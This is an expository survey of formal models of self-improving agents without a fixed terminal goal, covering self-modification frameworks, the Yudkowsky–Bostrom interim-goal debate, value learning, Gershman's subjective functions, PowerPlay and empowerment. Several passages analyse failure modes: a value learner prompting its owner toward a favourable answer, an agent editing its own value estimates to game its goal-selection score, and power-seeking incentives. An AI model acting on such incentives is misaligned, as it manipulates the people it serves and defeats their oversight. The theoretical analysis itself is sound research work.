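# Formal models of self-improving agents that lack a fixed terminal goal

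## What the model contains, and what it means to lack a terminal goal

A self-improving agent is a system that acts on its surroundings and can also change the parts of itself that choose its actions, such as a program that rewrites its own code or a robot that replaces its controller with a better one. Most mathematical models of such agents include a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number (higher meaning more preferred), and keep that rule fixed while the rest of the agent changes. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a well-known example, is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

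The utility function represents a terminal goal, which is something the agent pursues for its own sake. Some agents may not have a terminal goal, or may have one that changes. People, for example, often cannot say what they ultimately want, and when they can, they sometimes revise it. To model self-improvement in such an agent, the modeller has to replace the constant utility function with something else, and the choice of replacement depends on the sense in which the goal is missing.

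### The standard model

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, use a notation common in the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment answers with a percept $e_t$, which covers anything the agent observes, including a reward signal if there is one. The history $h_t$ is the record of all actions and percepts before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ maps each history to the next action. The belief $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the action just taken. The utility function $u$ gives every history a number between 0 and 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, shrinks value by the same proportion for each step of delay. The value of following $\pi$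 from history $h_t$ is then

$$V^{\pi}(h_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,u(h_{t+k+1})\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible futures, weighted by the probabilities in $\rho$. Since $u$ never exceeds 1, value never exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma=0.9$.

Suppose a robot sorts parcels, and $u$ is the share of parcels that went into the right bin in the latest step. On its coarse setting the robot gets 0.6 right at every step, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the value of sorting forever is 0.6 × 10 = 6. It could instead spend one step calibrating its camera, during which it sorts nothing. The robot believes calibration has a 75% chance of success. Success raises the share to 0.8 and failure leaves it at 0.6, so the expected share from the second step onward is 0.75, and the value of calibrating first is 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 = 6.75. Calibrating first is therefore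 better at $\gamma=0.9$, but below $\gamma=0.8$ the lost step outweighs the later gain. At $\gamma=0.5$, for example, the value of calibrating first is 0.75, compared with 1.2 for sorting straight away.

### Self-modification as part of an action

To add self-modification, Everitt and colleagues split each action into a pair, $a_t=(\check{a}_t,\pi_{t+1})$, where the first part affects the world and the second is the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that keeps choosing its present policy never modifies itself. Suppose the parcel robot can keep sorting at 0.6 while it installs a new program that gets 0.7 right from the next step on. The pair (sort, new program) is then worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.9, compared with 6 for (sort, same program). In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function, which determines the new policy.

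Learning alone does not count as self-modification here. "Calibrate, then use the fine setting if that worked and the coarse one if it did not" is a single policy, even though the robot's behaviour changes as it follows it. Q-learning, a standard algorithm whose estimates of the best action change with experience, is also a single policy, because the whole procedure is one map from histories to actions. By contrast, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, count a switch of update rule or learning schedule as one kind of self-modification, though they grant that it is also ordinary online learning with an extra layer of selection.

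Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, reuse the paired-action model for agents that make mistakes, and they are unusually explicit about its assumptions. The agent can make any modification at any time. Modifications have no direct effect on the environment, and the utility function assigns no reward or penalty to modification itself unless the modeller adds one. The model also assumes a clear boundary between the agent and its environment. They note that if the agent is physically part of its environment, it may not be possible to define which changes count as self-modification.

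### Six ways to lack a fixed terminal goal

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps to achieve something else. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formally represents an agent's terminal (or "final") goals by a utility function over final outcomes, and its instrumental goals by its choices between the situations it could put itself in. The parcel robot's terminal goal is to get parcels into the right bins, and calibrating the camera is an instrumental goal because it helps the robot do that.

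"No fixed terminal goal" can describe at least six different agents, and each calls for its own treatment.

| The agent | Example | The step that models it |
|---|---|---|
| ranks nothing | A program picks its next edit by a coin toss | Modelling an agent with no goal |
| is unsure what to rank highest | A household robot has yet to find out whether its owner cares more about speed or quiet | Modelling an agent that does not know its goal |
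| chooses its goals by a higher-order objective | A learner takes up whichever skill it is improving at fastest | Modelling an agent that sets its own goals |
| has goals that drift without any rule | A program's goal file picks up copying errors at each rewrite | Working out what happens over many modifications |
| seeks only to reach a level or stay within limits | A charger stops once the battery reaches 80% | Modelling an agent that stops at good enough |
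| leaves some options unranked | A planner has no ranking between a cheap, risky route and a dear, safe one | Modelling an agent with incomplete preferences |

An agent that ranks nothing is easy to confuse with one that leaves only some options unranked. In the standard notation, an agent that ranks nothing has a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. Tarsney remarks that such a system has in effect no final goals and seems not to be a genuine agent, and he sets the probability of meeting one to zero. That is reasonable for his purpose of predicting what agents do, but it leaves open what happens when such a system can still rewrite itself. An agent with some unranked options does rank others, and leaving options unranked does not mean it judges them equally good.

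An agent that is uncertain about its terminal goal can look like one whose goal is drifting. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, observes that humans often seem content to let their final values change, and suggests that this may be because they do not know precisely what those values are. Such an agent might have a constant terminal goal but a changing opinion about what it is. If the goal really drifts, there is no constant goal for the agent to have an opinion about, and no rule for predicting the next goal.

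The agent that seeks a level may still have a utility function, but it no longer has to take the best option. If the parcel robot accepts any plan worth at least 6, it accepts sorting on the coarse setting without comparing that plan with calibration, which is worth 6.75. An agent that maximises a utility function worth 1 above the level and 0 below it is different, because it will go to great lengths to make reaching the level slightly more probable.

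### Changing subgoals and changing goals

A system whose goals change every few minutes may still have a terminal goal. The parcel robot calibrates, then fetches parcels, then recharges, and drops each task when the task stops helping to fill the right bins. Bostrom says that an intelligent agent will "routinely" change its subgoals in light of new information. He also develops Stephen Omohundro's argument that agents have reason to protect their goals, but that argument concerns only terminal goals. As a rough test, a goal is terminal if the agent would keep it even after learning that it no longer served any further goal.

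An agent can also have reasons to change its terminal goals. Bostrom gives two examples. An agent might verifiably adopt keeping its promises as a terminal goal so that others will trade with it. It might also simplify its utility function because storing some part of it takes more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth. In both cases the agent adopts the new goal because doing so serves the old one, so it has a terminal goal at every moment even though that goal isn't fixed.

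*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) models an agent that picks its own goal state $g$ and receives a reward of 1 on reaching it and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses $g$ in a second, higher-level decision problem, whose state includes the current goal and any internal features of the agent that bear on the choice. Gershman points out that one can always rewrite this two-level problem as a single "flat" one by moving the agent's internal features into the environment. Hunger, for instance, can become part of the environment if the modeller draws the agent's boundary more tightly. The higher-order objective then looks just like a fixed terminal goal, which makes it difficult to say formally that the agent lacks one.

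Whether an agent sets its own goals depends partly on the level of description, so a claim that an agent has no fixed terminal goal means little until the modeller says at which level the goal is missing. The two-level version is still useful because, once the goal is chosen, the agent can search for a policy in a much smaller space but, as Gershman says, it may also persist with a bad goal for too long.

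### Why behaviour may not reveal the goal

It is hard to tell from an agent's behaviour which of the six kinds it is, because some utility function fits almost any behaviour. Everitt and colleagues construct such a function from any policy $\pi$ by letting $u^{\pi}$ equal 1 when the latest action is the one $\pi$ would choose, and 0 otherwise. In the model without self-modification, $\pi$ is then optimal for $u^{\pi}$. For example, a parcel robot that spins on the spot all day scores 1 at every step under the function built from its own policy, and reaches the maximum value of 10. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes the same point with a creature that only twitches.

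Some theorems derive expected-utility maximisation from consistent preferences. Discussing these theorems, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah concluded that describing a system as a maximiser does not show that it has a goal, because every behaviour maximises some utility function but not every behaviour is goal-directed. A LessWrong post, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts the logic but holds that Shah misses an important connection between consistency and goal-directed behaviour.

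*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility trivially describes any behaviour when the utility function is defined over histories of actions. A utility function over outcomes can rule some behaviour out. Suppose the robot spends battery charge to move a parcel from bin A to bin B, more to move it to bin C, and more again to return it to A. If utility depends only on where the parcel ends up and how much charge remains, and more charge is better, the round trip is never the best plan, because leaving the parcel in A gives the same final location with more charge. A function over histories can assign the round trip the highest utility. Shah's logical point therefore stands, but it is an empirical question whether the way people build and train a given system gives it preferences over outcomes.

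*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes a less demanding approach. It starts from a stated utility function and measures how well the pursuit of it predicts what the system does. The comparison covers policies at every level of competence, so a system can pursue the goal badly and still count as goal-directed. Working against the goal also counts, so a mouse that avoids cheese as effectively as possible can score as high as one that seeks it. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine cases where it is unclear whether a system has a goal, or which goal it has. In a maze without cheese, random wandering looks the same as a search for cheese. The measure gives that mouse a score of zero, but it gives every other behaviour in the maze zero as well. Even with cheese present, the mouse's goal could be this piece, any piece, or an end to hunger. They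 argue that training a classifier on a neural network's internal states does not solve the problem, because someone still has to decide how finely to distinguish one goal from another.

They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property and reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems stronger than their examples require. Swapping the cheese for another food would rule out some candidate goals, even if no series of experiments could narrow them to one. A weaker conclusion is enough for modelling: the modeller assumes a goal or its absence, and states that assumption along with whether the goal concerns outcomes or histories.

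### Five questions for any such model

1. What ranks the options? In the standard model $u$ does. Its replacement may be a set of candidate utility functions, a higher-order objective, a level to reach, a partial ranking, or nothing.

2. What can the agent change? The paired-action model offers the policy or the utility function. Wang and colleagues separate five things: the update rule, the range of hypotheses the agent can represent, the architecture through which information flows, the computing substrate, and the part that selects and approves further edits. The differences matter. A learner that fits curves to data can switch to a faster fitting method and still have the same curves available, whereas permission to use more complicated curves changes what it can learn and how easily it can be misled.

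3. What does a change cost? If installing the new program stops the parcel robot for one step, the value of installing falls from 6.9 to 6.3. Two lost steps bring it to 5.67, below the 6 it would get by leaving itself alone. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) lets an agent modify itself only for a strict increase in value, on the ground that there is no reason to go to the effort otherwise, but a strict increase may still be smaller than the effort.

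4. Whose standard judges the successor, the agent that exists after the change? Imagine a program that gets only 0.3 of the parcels right but comes with a utility function that scores every step as 1. From the moment it takes over, it is worth 10 by its own standard and 3 by the old one. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent's incentive to alter its own goals turns on this choice. Without a fixed utility function, "the old one" may not pick anything out.

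5. How does the agent, or anyone else, check the gain? The figure of 0.7 for the new program was an assumption. The Gödel machine demands a proof. Wang and colleagues propose two checks that a program can run: the modified learner must do better by a set margin on data kept aside for the test, and its capacity, roughly the variety of patterns it can fit, must stay under a cap that depends on how much data there is. The cap is there because a learner free to grow without limit can keep improving its score on a small sample while losing the ability to generalise from it.

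## Modelling an agent that has no goal or does not know its goal

### An agent that values every outcome equally

If the utility function $u$ assigns the same value $c$ to every history, every policy is worth $c/(1-\gamma)$, so every self-modification yields zero gain. If the acceptance rule (the test a modification must pass before the agent makes it) requires a strict gain, the agent never changes. It would reject a rewrite that doubled its program's speed as well as one that erased its memory.

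The result changes if the agent chooses at random between equally good options, as Tarsney assumes his agents do. Suppose an indifferent program chooses this way, at every step, between leaving itself unchanged and nine possible rewrites, one of which installs a utility function that ranks outcomes. If the other eight leave it indifferent and still able to rewrite itself, it will take ten steps on average to install the goal. The program has no reason to install it, but once installed, the goal gives it reasons to choose some actions over others.

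Tarsney excludes the indifferent agent from his results because it effectively has no final goals, and his strongest result on power depends on this exclusion. In the proof of that result, an agent gains from having more options because it can shift some probability from a worse outcome to a better one. An indifferent agent can't gain in this way because it doesn't prefer any outcome to another.

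In a mailing-list exchange in September 1998, Rob Harris concluded that an AI "won't do anything spontaneously" if nobody programs it to want anything. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed, in a reply dismissing the stereotype of the rebellious machine (*Re: AI Prime Directive*, 1998). Eight days earlier, however, his announcement of *Coding a Transhuman AI* had listed a section on "Interim Goal Systems", his term for a way a program might start with no goal and reason its way to one.

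### The interim goal argument

Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: FAQ Additions*, gives the argument in steps. The program starts with a blank slate and considers two hypotheses: that some goal has a value other than zero, and that all goals have a value of zero. It does not know how probable either is. If all goals have zero value, every choice is as good as every other, so that hypothesis cannot favour any act. Write $p$ for the probability that something has value and $v(a)$ for the value of act $a$. Then

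$$EU(a)=p\times\mathbb{E}[v(a)\mid\text{something has value}]+(1-p)\times 0$$

Let $p$ be the probability that anything has value. Suppose one act has an expected value of 4 if anything does, and another has 2. At $p=0.5$ their overall expected values are 2 and 1, and at $p=0.001$ they are 0.004 and 0.002. The first act ranks higher at any $p$ above 0, so the program doesn't need to know $p$. Yudkowsky stresses that the program only acts as if something has value, and does not have to believe it.

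Yudkowsky expects a general AI to have rules of thumb that apply to any goal, such as "thinking about a goal helps to achieve it". Applied to the unknown valuable goal $G$, this rule gives the program the goal of thinking about $G$. He calls such goals interim goals and thinks they can arise in any AI that reasons about its own reasoning and learns from observation. They could then conflict with the goals its programmers installed.

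### When good and bad are equally likely

The formula ranks acts only if their expected values differ. Bostrom (1999), in the same thread, objected that no recommendation follows unless the agent already has some probabilistic knowledge of what is valuable. If it has none, trying to discover what has value might itself be horribly bad. The formula can represent this ignorance by making every assignment of values to acts as probable as the same assignment with the signs reversed. The expected value of each act is then 0, and multiplying by $p$ leaves it at 0.

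Two days earlier, Yudkowsky had claimed that the probabilities are not symmetrical in this way. He wrote that joy is more likely than pain to be good, and that higher intelligence is more likely to lead to the best future. He compared choice to a heat engine, which runs on differences. Even a small difference would be enough to rank acts. An act with a 51% chance of being worth +1 and a 49% chance of being worth −1 has an expected value of 0.02. But these are assumptions about value, and an agent that started from the opposite assumptions would make the opposite choices using the same formula. The claim about intelligence is also close to an assumption that self-improvement is good, which is part of what the argument was meant to establish.

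An agent can have a reason to learn even if its beliefs are symmetrical. Suppose act A is worth +1 and act B is worth −1, or the reverse, at even odds. Either act then has an expected value of 0. If the agent can first find out for certain which act is good, and doing so subtracts 0.1, learning first has an expected value of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Bostrom's worry that the search might be horrible does not change this figure, because under symmetrical beliefs the search is just as likely to be wonderful, and the two possibilities average to zero.

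He is right, though, that the agent needs some initial knowledge. It must know that its evidence has some connection with what is valuable. If the evidence points to the better act with probability $r$, learning first is worth $r-(1-r)-0.1=2r-1.1$, which is positive only when $r$ is above 0.55. If $r$ is 0.5, the evidence is uninformative and the agent loses 0.1 by learning first.

Tarsney's ways of acquiring information include any cognitive self-improvement that lets an agent extract more from the evidence it already has. He relates this to I. J. Good's (1966) theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected utility maximiser, since the agent can always ignore it. Suppose the agent's present program reads the evidence correctly 60% of the time and a rewrite would raise that to 90%. The value of learning first would rise from 0.1 to 0.7, so the rewrite is worthwhile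 if making it loses the agent less than 0.6 in value.

By contrast, if a rewrite only makes the agent more powerful, doubling the effects of both acts to +2 and −2, it is worth nothing to an agent that cannot learn which act has which effect, because the average is still 0. For an agent that can learn this for certain, the same rewrite raises the value of learning first from 0.9 to 1.9. The case for self-improvement under total ignorance of value therefore needs the premise that the agent can learn what has value.

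These figures all assume that something has value. If the 0.1 lost by learning also matters only when something has value, multiplying the figures by $p$, the probability that something does, shrinks them without changing their sign. If the 0.1 is a loss either way, learning first is worth $p-0.1$, so an agent that gives only a 5% chance to anything having value should not learn first.

### Value that does not cancel

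That last case conflicts with the claim that the other hypothesis contributes zero. Fabulich (1999) attacked the claim directly in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. He argued that some goals may have value to one agent and not to anyone else, and that these subjective goals are real and still count in the calculation. If an AI took him apart for spare parts, the result might have positive value for the AI and negative value for him, and both valuations would be correct.

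Replacing the 0 in the formula with a subjective value $s(a)$ can make the ranking depend on $p$, which the program was supposed not to need. Suppose that building the AI is worth +1 if there is objective value and −0.5 to Fabulich if there is not, while not building it is worth 0 either way. Building then scores $p-0.5(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above one third.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that his system makes no assumption about whether value is relative to an observer. He said the AI assumes only that one option is "most correct", and that Fabulich could add "to the AI". The reply defends the program's own calculation, but Fabulich had asked whether he should support building the program, and an option that is most correct for the AI may be bad for him. It also does not address symmetry, since knowing that one option is most correct does not help the AI find it.

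Bostrom's second objection was that a rational agent maximises expected utility according to its present preferences. A person who would rather play computer games than search for objective values therefore has no reason to search. This seems a good reply to anyone who uses the interim goal argument to tell people what to do, but it is weaker when the argument is applied to a blank-slate program, which has no present preferences.

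In a September 2000 message on AI goals, Yudkowsky still held that a program needs no initial goals to run, but he now thought its programmers could add default goals in case there is no "meaning of life". In the formula, this amounts to choosing $s(a)$ on purpose.

Yudkowsky later rejected the original argument altogether. His essay *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) traces the change to his thought in 2000 that some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life is meaningless. The essay identifies his mistake as equating "right" with whatever a universally compelling argument would support. A companion essay, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, adds that a world where every outcome is worth 100 would cancel out just like one where every outcome is worth 0, since both add the same amount to every act. He had been treating utility as a substance that outcomes contain, when it only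 represents how an agent ranks them. A hypothesis that treats all acts alike still cannot affect the choice between them, but the argument never showed that the alternative to objective value is such a hypothesis.

### Learning the goal from evidence

The two-act example needs evidence that bears on value, and pure reasoning may not supply any. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treats the programmers as a source of such evidence. The AI treats its top-level goal as an uncertain, correctable description of what they were trying to specify. Yudkowsky's ideal, set out before any trade-offs, is a "truly perfect" AI that would act well even if all its programmers had described the goal wrongly. If a later researcher published a better design based on a different philosophy, this AI would redesign itself to match.

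Some apparent uncertainty about goals is really uncertainty about facts. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where one political faction wants everyone to drive on the right and another wants everyone on the left. Both want fewer accidents, so an AI that controls the traffic only has to learn which side is safer.

Daniel Dewey's value learner (2011) is a general model of an agent that is uncertain about its goal. As Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, describes it, the agent considers every possible utility function and averages them, weighting each by its guess that the function is the right one. The rule that sets the weights is the "value criterion". In the notation used here,

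$$U(h)=\sum_{u}P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

where $P(u\mid h)$ is the weight of candidate $u$ after history $h$.

The household robot does not know whether its owner cares more about speed or quiet, so each goal has a weight of one half. The robot can run one of three programs.

| Program | Score if the owner wants speed | Score if the owner wants quiet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
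| Quiet | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without further evidence, the robot runs the mixed program. If it can ask the owner, with a penalty of 0.1 for asking, it gets 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A rewrite then becomes available that raises the fast program's score from 0.8 to 1 but deletes the other two programs. Installing it immediately has an expected score of 0.5. Asking first, and installing it only if the owner wants speed, has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.8. Uncertainty about the goal therefore gives the robot a reason to delay a modification it cannot undo.

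The example works only if the value criterion handles evidence sensibly. When the rewrite is available, the robot scores 1 if the answer is "speed" and 0.8 if it is "quiet". If the criterion accepts whatever the owner says, the robot does best by prompting the owner to say "speed", which scores 0.9 after the penalty for asking. A criterion that gives no weight to a prompted answer removes this incentive.

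The candidate utility functions also need a common scale. If the modeller multiplies every score for quiet by ten, the robot's behaviour under either goal alone stays the same, but the averages become 0.4 for the fast program, 4 for the quiet one and 2.75 for the mixed one. The robot now runs the quiet program, although the evidence is still evenly balanced between the two goals. Restricting every utility function to the range from 0 to 1 fixes the scale by convention, but no observation of the owner's behaviour could show that the convention is correct.

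Petersen also repeats Bostrom's verdict that the model is "wildly computationally intractable". He points out that it shifts most of the problem to specifying a detailed value criterion and updating its probabilities, and nobody knows how to do either.

### Whether uncertainty is a fixed goal at one remove

Dewey's value learner is formally a standard maximiser with a complicated utility function, as long as the value criterion stays the same. Each candidate utility function $u$ and the rule $P(u\mid h)$ are fixed, so $U$ is also a fixed function from histories to numbers. Gershman's two-level agent similarly becomes an ordinary one when the modeller redraws its boundary. Describing the learner as uncertain is still useful, because a designer can write down the candidates and the criterion without knowing which candidate is right.

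Petersen gives a general argument, which he calls Hume's dilemma, that some standard of this kind seems unavoidable. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, the old goal must have failed by some further standard, and that standard was the real final goal. If the agent had no reason, the change was arbitrary and the agent learned nothing. Yet people do seem to learn what they ultimately want. Petersen proposes that they fill in vague goals by making them coherent with their other goals and beliefs, so learning final goals amounts to reasoning about them. He holds that coherence is too formal a standard to count as a goal itself. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips has to revise its goal if it both requires and forbids clips shorter than 20 nanometres.

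Requiring coherence can rule out some goals, but it may leave too many. Petersen himself cites Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. If the agent cannot use coherence to choose between Caligula's goal and a kinder one, it needs another standard, and the dilemma applies to that standard too.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about this in their 1999 exchange. In a message of 1 March, Bostrom held that people revise their less fundamental values in light of more fundamental ones, and that the fundamental ones may change, but not by rational decision. Yudkowsky offered religious conversion as a counterexample because he thought people switch fundamental values all the time when they convert. Conversion shows that such values change, but a convert may have been following a deeper standard, such as a wish to believe what is true,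 or may have had no standard at all.

Yudkowsky (1999) also argued, in *Comparative AI disasters*, that a goal with reasons behind it would survive self-modification better than one without. He imagines two AIs that at first make the same choices. One has "maximise joy" as an initial goal with no justification. The other derives the same aim from the belief that pleasure is more likely to be good than pain. Both then redesign the part of themselves that stores goals. The second AI can carry its aim over by translating the reasoning, whereas the first may decide that its unexplained goal was a side effect of the old design and drop it. The result of this thought experiment depends on how the first AI judges the redesign. If it judges by expected joy, it has every reason to carry the goal over. It would drop the goal only if it already had some other standard by which a goal without a justification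 counts as a mistake.

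## Modelling an agent that sets its own goals

An agent that sets its own goals chooses them using a higher-order objective. Proposed objectives measure how far the agent will exceed its own expectations, which tasks it can solve, how much it learns about the world, or how much of the world it can control.

### Choosing goals by expected surprise

Gershman calls his standard a "subjective function", because it depends on the state of the particular agent and not on an outside task. In his two-level model, where the agent first chooses a goal $g$ and then pursues it, $V_g$ is the discounted reward the agent can really expect from its policy. The agent also keeps an estimate of that value, $\hat V_g$, and corrects it after each step by the prediction error

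$$\delta_t=R_g(s_t)+\gamma\hat V_g(s_{t+1})-\hat V_g(s_t)$$

where $R_g$ is the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The error is positive when things go better than the agent expected.

If the agent chose goals by their value, it would keep choosing the nearest one it could reach. Gershman therefore replaces the rewards in the value formula with prediction errors:

$$U_g=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\delta_t\right]=V_g-\hat V_g$$

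The second equality holds because each step's error adds a discounted estimate of the next state's value, and the following step's error subtracts the same amount. Only the rewards, which add up to $V_g$, and the initial estimate remain. The value estimates have to stay fixed, or nearly so, while the agent computes the sum.

Gershman gives five criteria for a good standard:

1. The agent should come to achieve a broad range of goals, without circling among a few.
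2. It should widen that range efficiently, by choosing goals within its present reach and moving on once it has achieved them.
3. The standard should reuse calculations that the agent already makes when it pursues a goal.
4. The agent should find it hard to game the standard by deceiving itself.
5. The standard should not depend much on debatable modelling choices, such as whether hunger is part of the state.

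He argues that expected prediction error meets each of these except the last, where he only asserts it.

He also offers a mixed rule for agents that still care about value once they have nothing left to learn. It weights value by $\alpha$, which is between 0 and 1, and prediction error by $1-\alpha$, which simplifies to $V_g-(1-\alpha)\hat V_g$. Suppose an agent can choose from three goals, and each task ends when the agent reaches the goal, so no goal is worth more than 1.

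| Goal | $V$ | $\hat V$ | Prediction error only | Mixed rule, $\alpha=0.5$ | Mixed rule, $\alpha=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Learnable | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On prediction error alone, the agent picks the learnable goal, because it already correctly expects to succeed at the mastered goal and fail at the third. Under the mixed rule, the mastered goal scores $0.9\alpha$ and the learnable one $0.4+0.2\alpha$, so the agent switches to the mastered goal once $\alpha$ exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. Learning can also cause the switch. At $\alpha=0.3$, the agent returns to the mastered goal once its estimate for the learnable one rises above about 0.47, which is still 0.13 too low.

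The table contains numbers the agent would not have. If it knew the learnable goal was worth 0.6, it would have no reason to keep an estimate of 0.2. It therefore needs a separate way to predict its own errors. An algorithm by Parker and Sheppard (2025), which Gershman cites as the closest existing work, does this by learning how much error to expect from each action. Gershman says his own framework is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm, and he leaves open how well it would cope with a vast range of goals. The Gershman Lab's *Working papers* page lists his paper as submitted, so it may not have been peer reviewed.

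Choosing suitable goals seems to be a separate skill from achieving them. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) placed a pretrained language model in an open-ended environment where it had to generate its own goals. The agent repeated tasks, was sensitive to prompt design, and failed to identify what was worth storing for later. The paper attributes these failures to training on single, well-defined problems and expects different training to fix them, so newer models may not share them.

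### Whether the agent can cheat

An agent that chooses its own rewards could decide that every state counts as success. Gershman replies that the agent would soon learn to expect success everywhere, and its prediction error would fall to 0. It could also learn more slowly to keep its errors large, but then it would achieve less, which would lower $V$.

The reply about universal success works only if $\alpha$ is 0. Under the mixed rule, a goal that every state satisfies still scores $\alpha$ after the agent has learned to expect it. This is higher than the mastered goal's score for any $\alpha$ above 0, and higher than the learnable goal's for any $\alpha$ above 0.5. Gershman comes close to conceding this in a footnote, where he suggests that people may have different values of $\alpha$, which determine how prone they are to self-deception.

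The reply about slow learning assumes that an agent with poor estimates also performs poorly, but an agent that can modify itself might perform well despite poor estimates. If it can edit $\hat V$ without changing its policy, it can reset its estimate for the mastered goal from 0.9 to 0 before every attempt. Each attempt then scores 0.9, compared with 0.4 for learning something new. A modeller can prevent this by making $\hat V$ uneditable, or by scoring every edit with the estimate the agent held beforehand, which gives 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

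The sign of the error also matters. Suppose the agent overestimates a goal, with $V=0.2$ and $\hat V=0.6$. Some earlier curiosity methods use the absolute error, 0.4, so this goal would look as attractive as the learnable one. Gershman keeps the sign, and the score of −0.4 steers the agent away from disappointment but also gives it a reason not to find out that it is wrong. He counts this in the theory's favour because people at risk of Huntington's disease similarly tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. For a self-improving agent it is a defect, since the agent would leave its most inflated estimates uncorrected.

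### PowerPlay

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, measures progress by the tasks an agent can solve, and has the agent invent the tasks. The method searches through candidate programs. Each candidate has a limited time to invent a task, modify the current problem solver, and show three things:

- the current solver cannot do the new task;
- the modified solver can do it;
- the modified solver can still do every earlier task.

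The first candidate to succeed provides the next task and the next solver, and the search starts again. In one version, each extra bit of program length halves a candidate's share of the time, and the overall time limit keeps doubling until one succeeds.

Suppose the parcel robot can sort red and blue parcels. A modification that lets it sort green parcels passes as long as the robot can still sort red and blue ones. Tasks can include limits on time and storage, so sorting the red parcels in eight seconds is a new task for a robot that used to need ten. Requiring each speed-up to save a minimum amount of time prevents an endless series of tiny ones.

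The simplest way to check for forgetting is to run the modified solver on every task so far. The hundredth modification then requires 100 tests, and the first hundred together require 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050, even if the search finds a good candidate at the first attempt every time. Schmidhuber points out that the number of tests need not grow this way if the program records which of its components each task uses, because it then only has to retest the tasks that a modification could affect. If the hundredth modification changed components used by three earlier tasks, it would need four tests instead of 100, one for each of those tasks and one for the new task. Since checking time counts against a candidate, the search also tends to find modifications that affect few earlier tasks.

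Checking takes even less computation if a modification can only add code, because the old solutions then remain intact. But the program could then invent trivial tasks forever and add separate code for each. Schmidhuber expects it to start reusing code when storage runs out, and usually sooner, because tasks that existing code can partly solve are often easier to find.

The strict rule against forgetting has other drawbacks. New tasks become harder to find as the list of old ones grows, and a long run of easy tasks can delay a hard but more useful one. A softer variant accepts a modification if it lowers the total cost of all tasks so far by a set margin, so the solver can lose an old skill if the savings elsewhere are large enough. Schmidhuber also acknowledges that skills from self-invented tasks may not help with tasks that people set, and may even slow the solver down. This is less of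 a problem for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a later self-rewriting program whose designers chose its test tasks.

### Seeking knowledge or control

Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents maximise what they learn instead of a reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define two versions. The agent has several hypotheses $\nu$ about its environment, each with a weight $w_\nu$, and $\xi$ is the weighted average of their predictions. For a single step with action $a$ and percept $e$, the two values are

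$$H(a)=-\sum_e \xi(e\mid a)\log_2\xi(e\mid a)$$

$$I(a)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\sum_e \nu(e\mid a)\log_2\frac{\nu(e\mid a)}{\xi(e\mid a)}$$

An entropy-seeking agent maximises $H$, its uncertainty about what it will observe. An information-seeking agent maximises $I$, the amount it expects to learn from the observation about which hypothesis is true.

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures control. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions $A$ to its later sensor readings $S$:

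$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a)}I(S;A)$$

Here $I(S;A)$ is the information the readings carry about the actions, and the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities $p(a)$. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about. A robot that can move in four directions or stay put has an empowerment of $\log_2 5$, about 2.3 bits, on an open floor. It has 1 bit at the end of a corridor and none in a locked box.

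These measures can disagree about where an agent should go. Suppose a robot can visit a screen of static, which shows one of eight patterns at random at each step, a sign that is permanently red or permanently blue, or a lamp whose switch it already understands. It can only watch the screen and the sign. For the next step at each place, the scores in bits are:

| Place | Entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
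|---|---|---|---|
| Screen of static | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown sign | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp with a switch | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entropy-seeking agent's standard failure is to go to the static and stay there, because it can never learn to predict the patterns. Leike and Hutter write that noise distracts the agent from telling environments apart. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two knowledge-seeking measures coincide if every environment the agent considers possible is deterministic.

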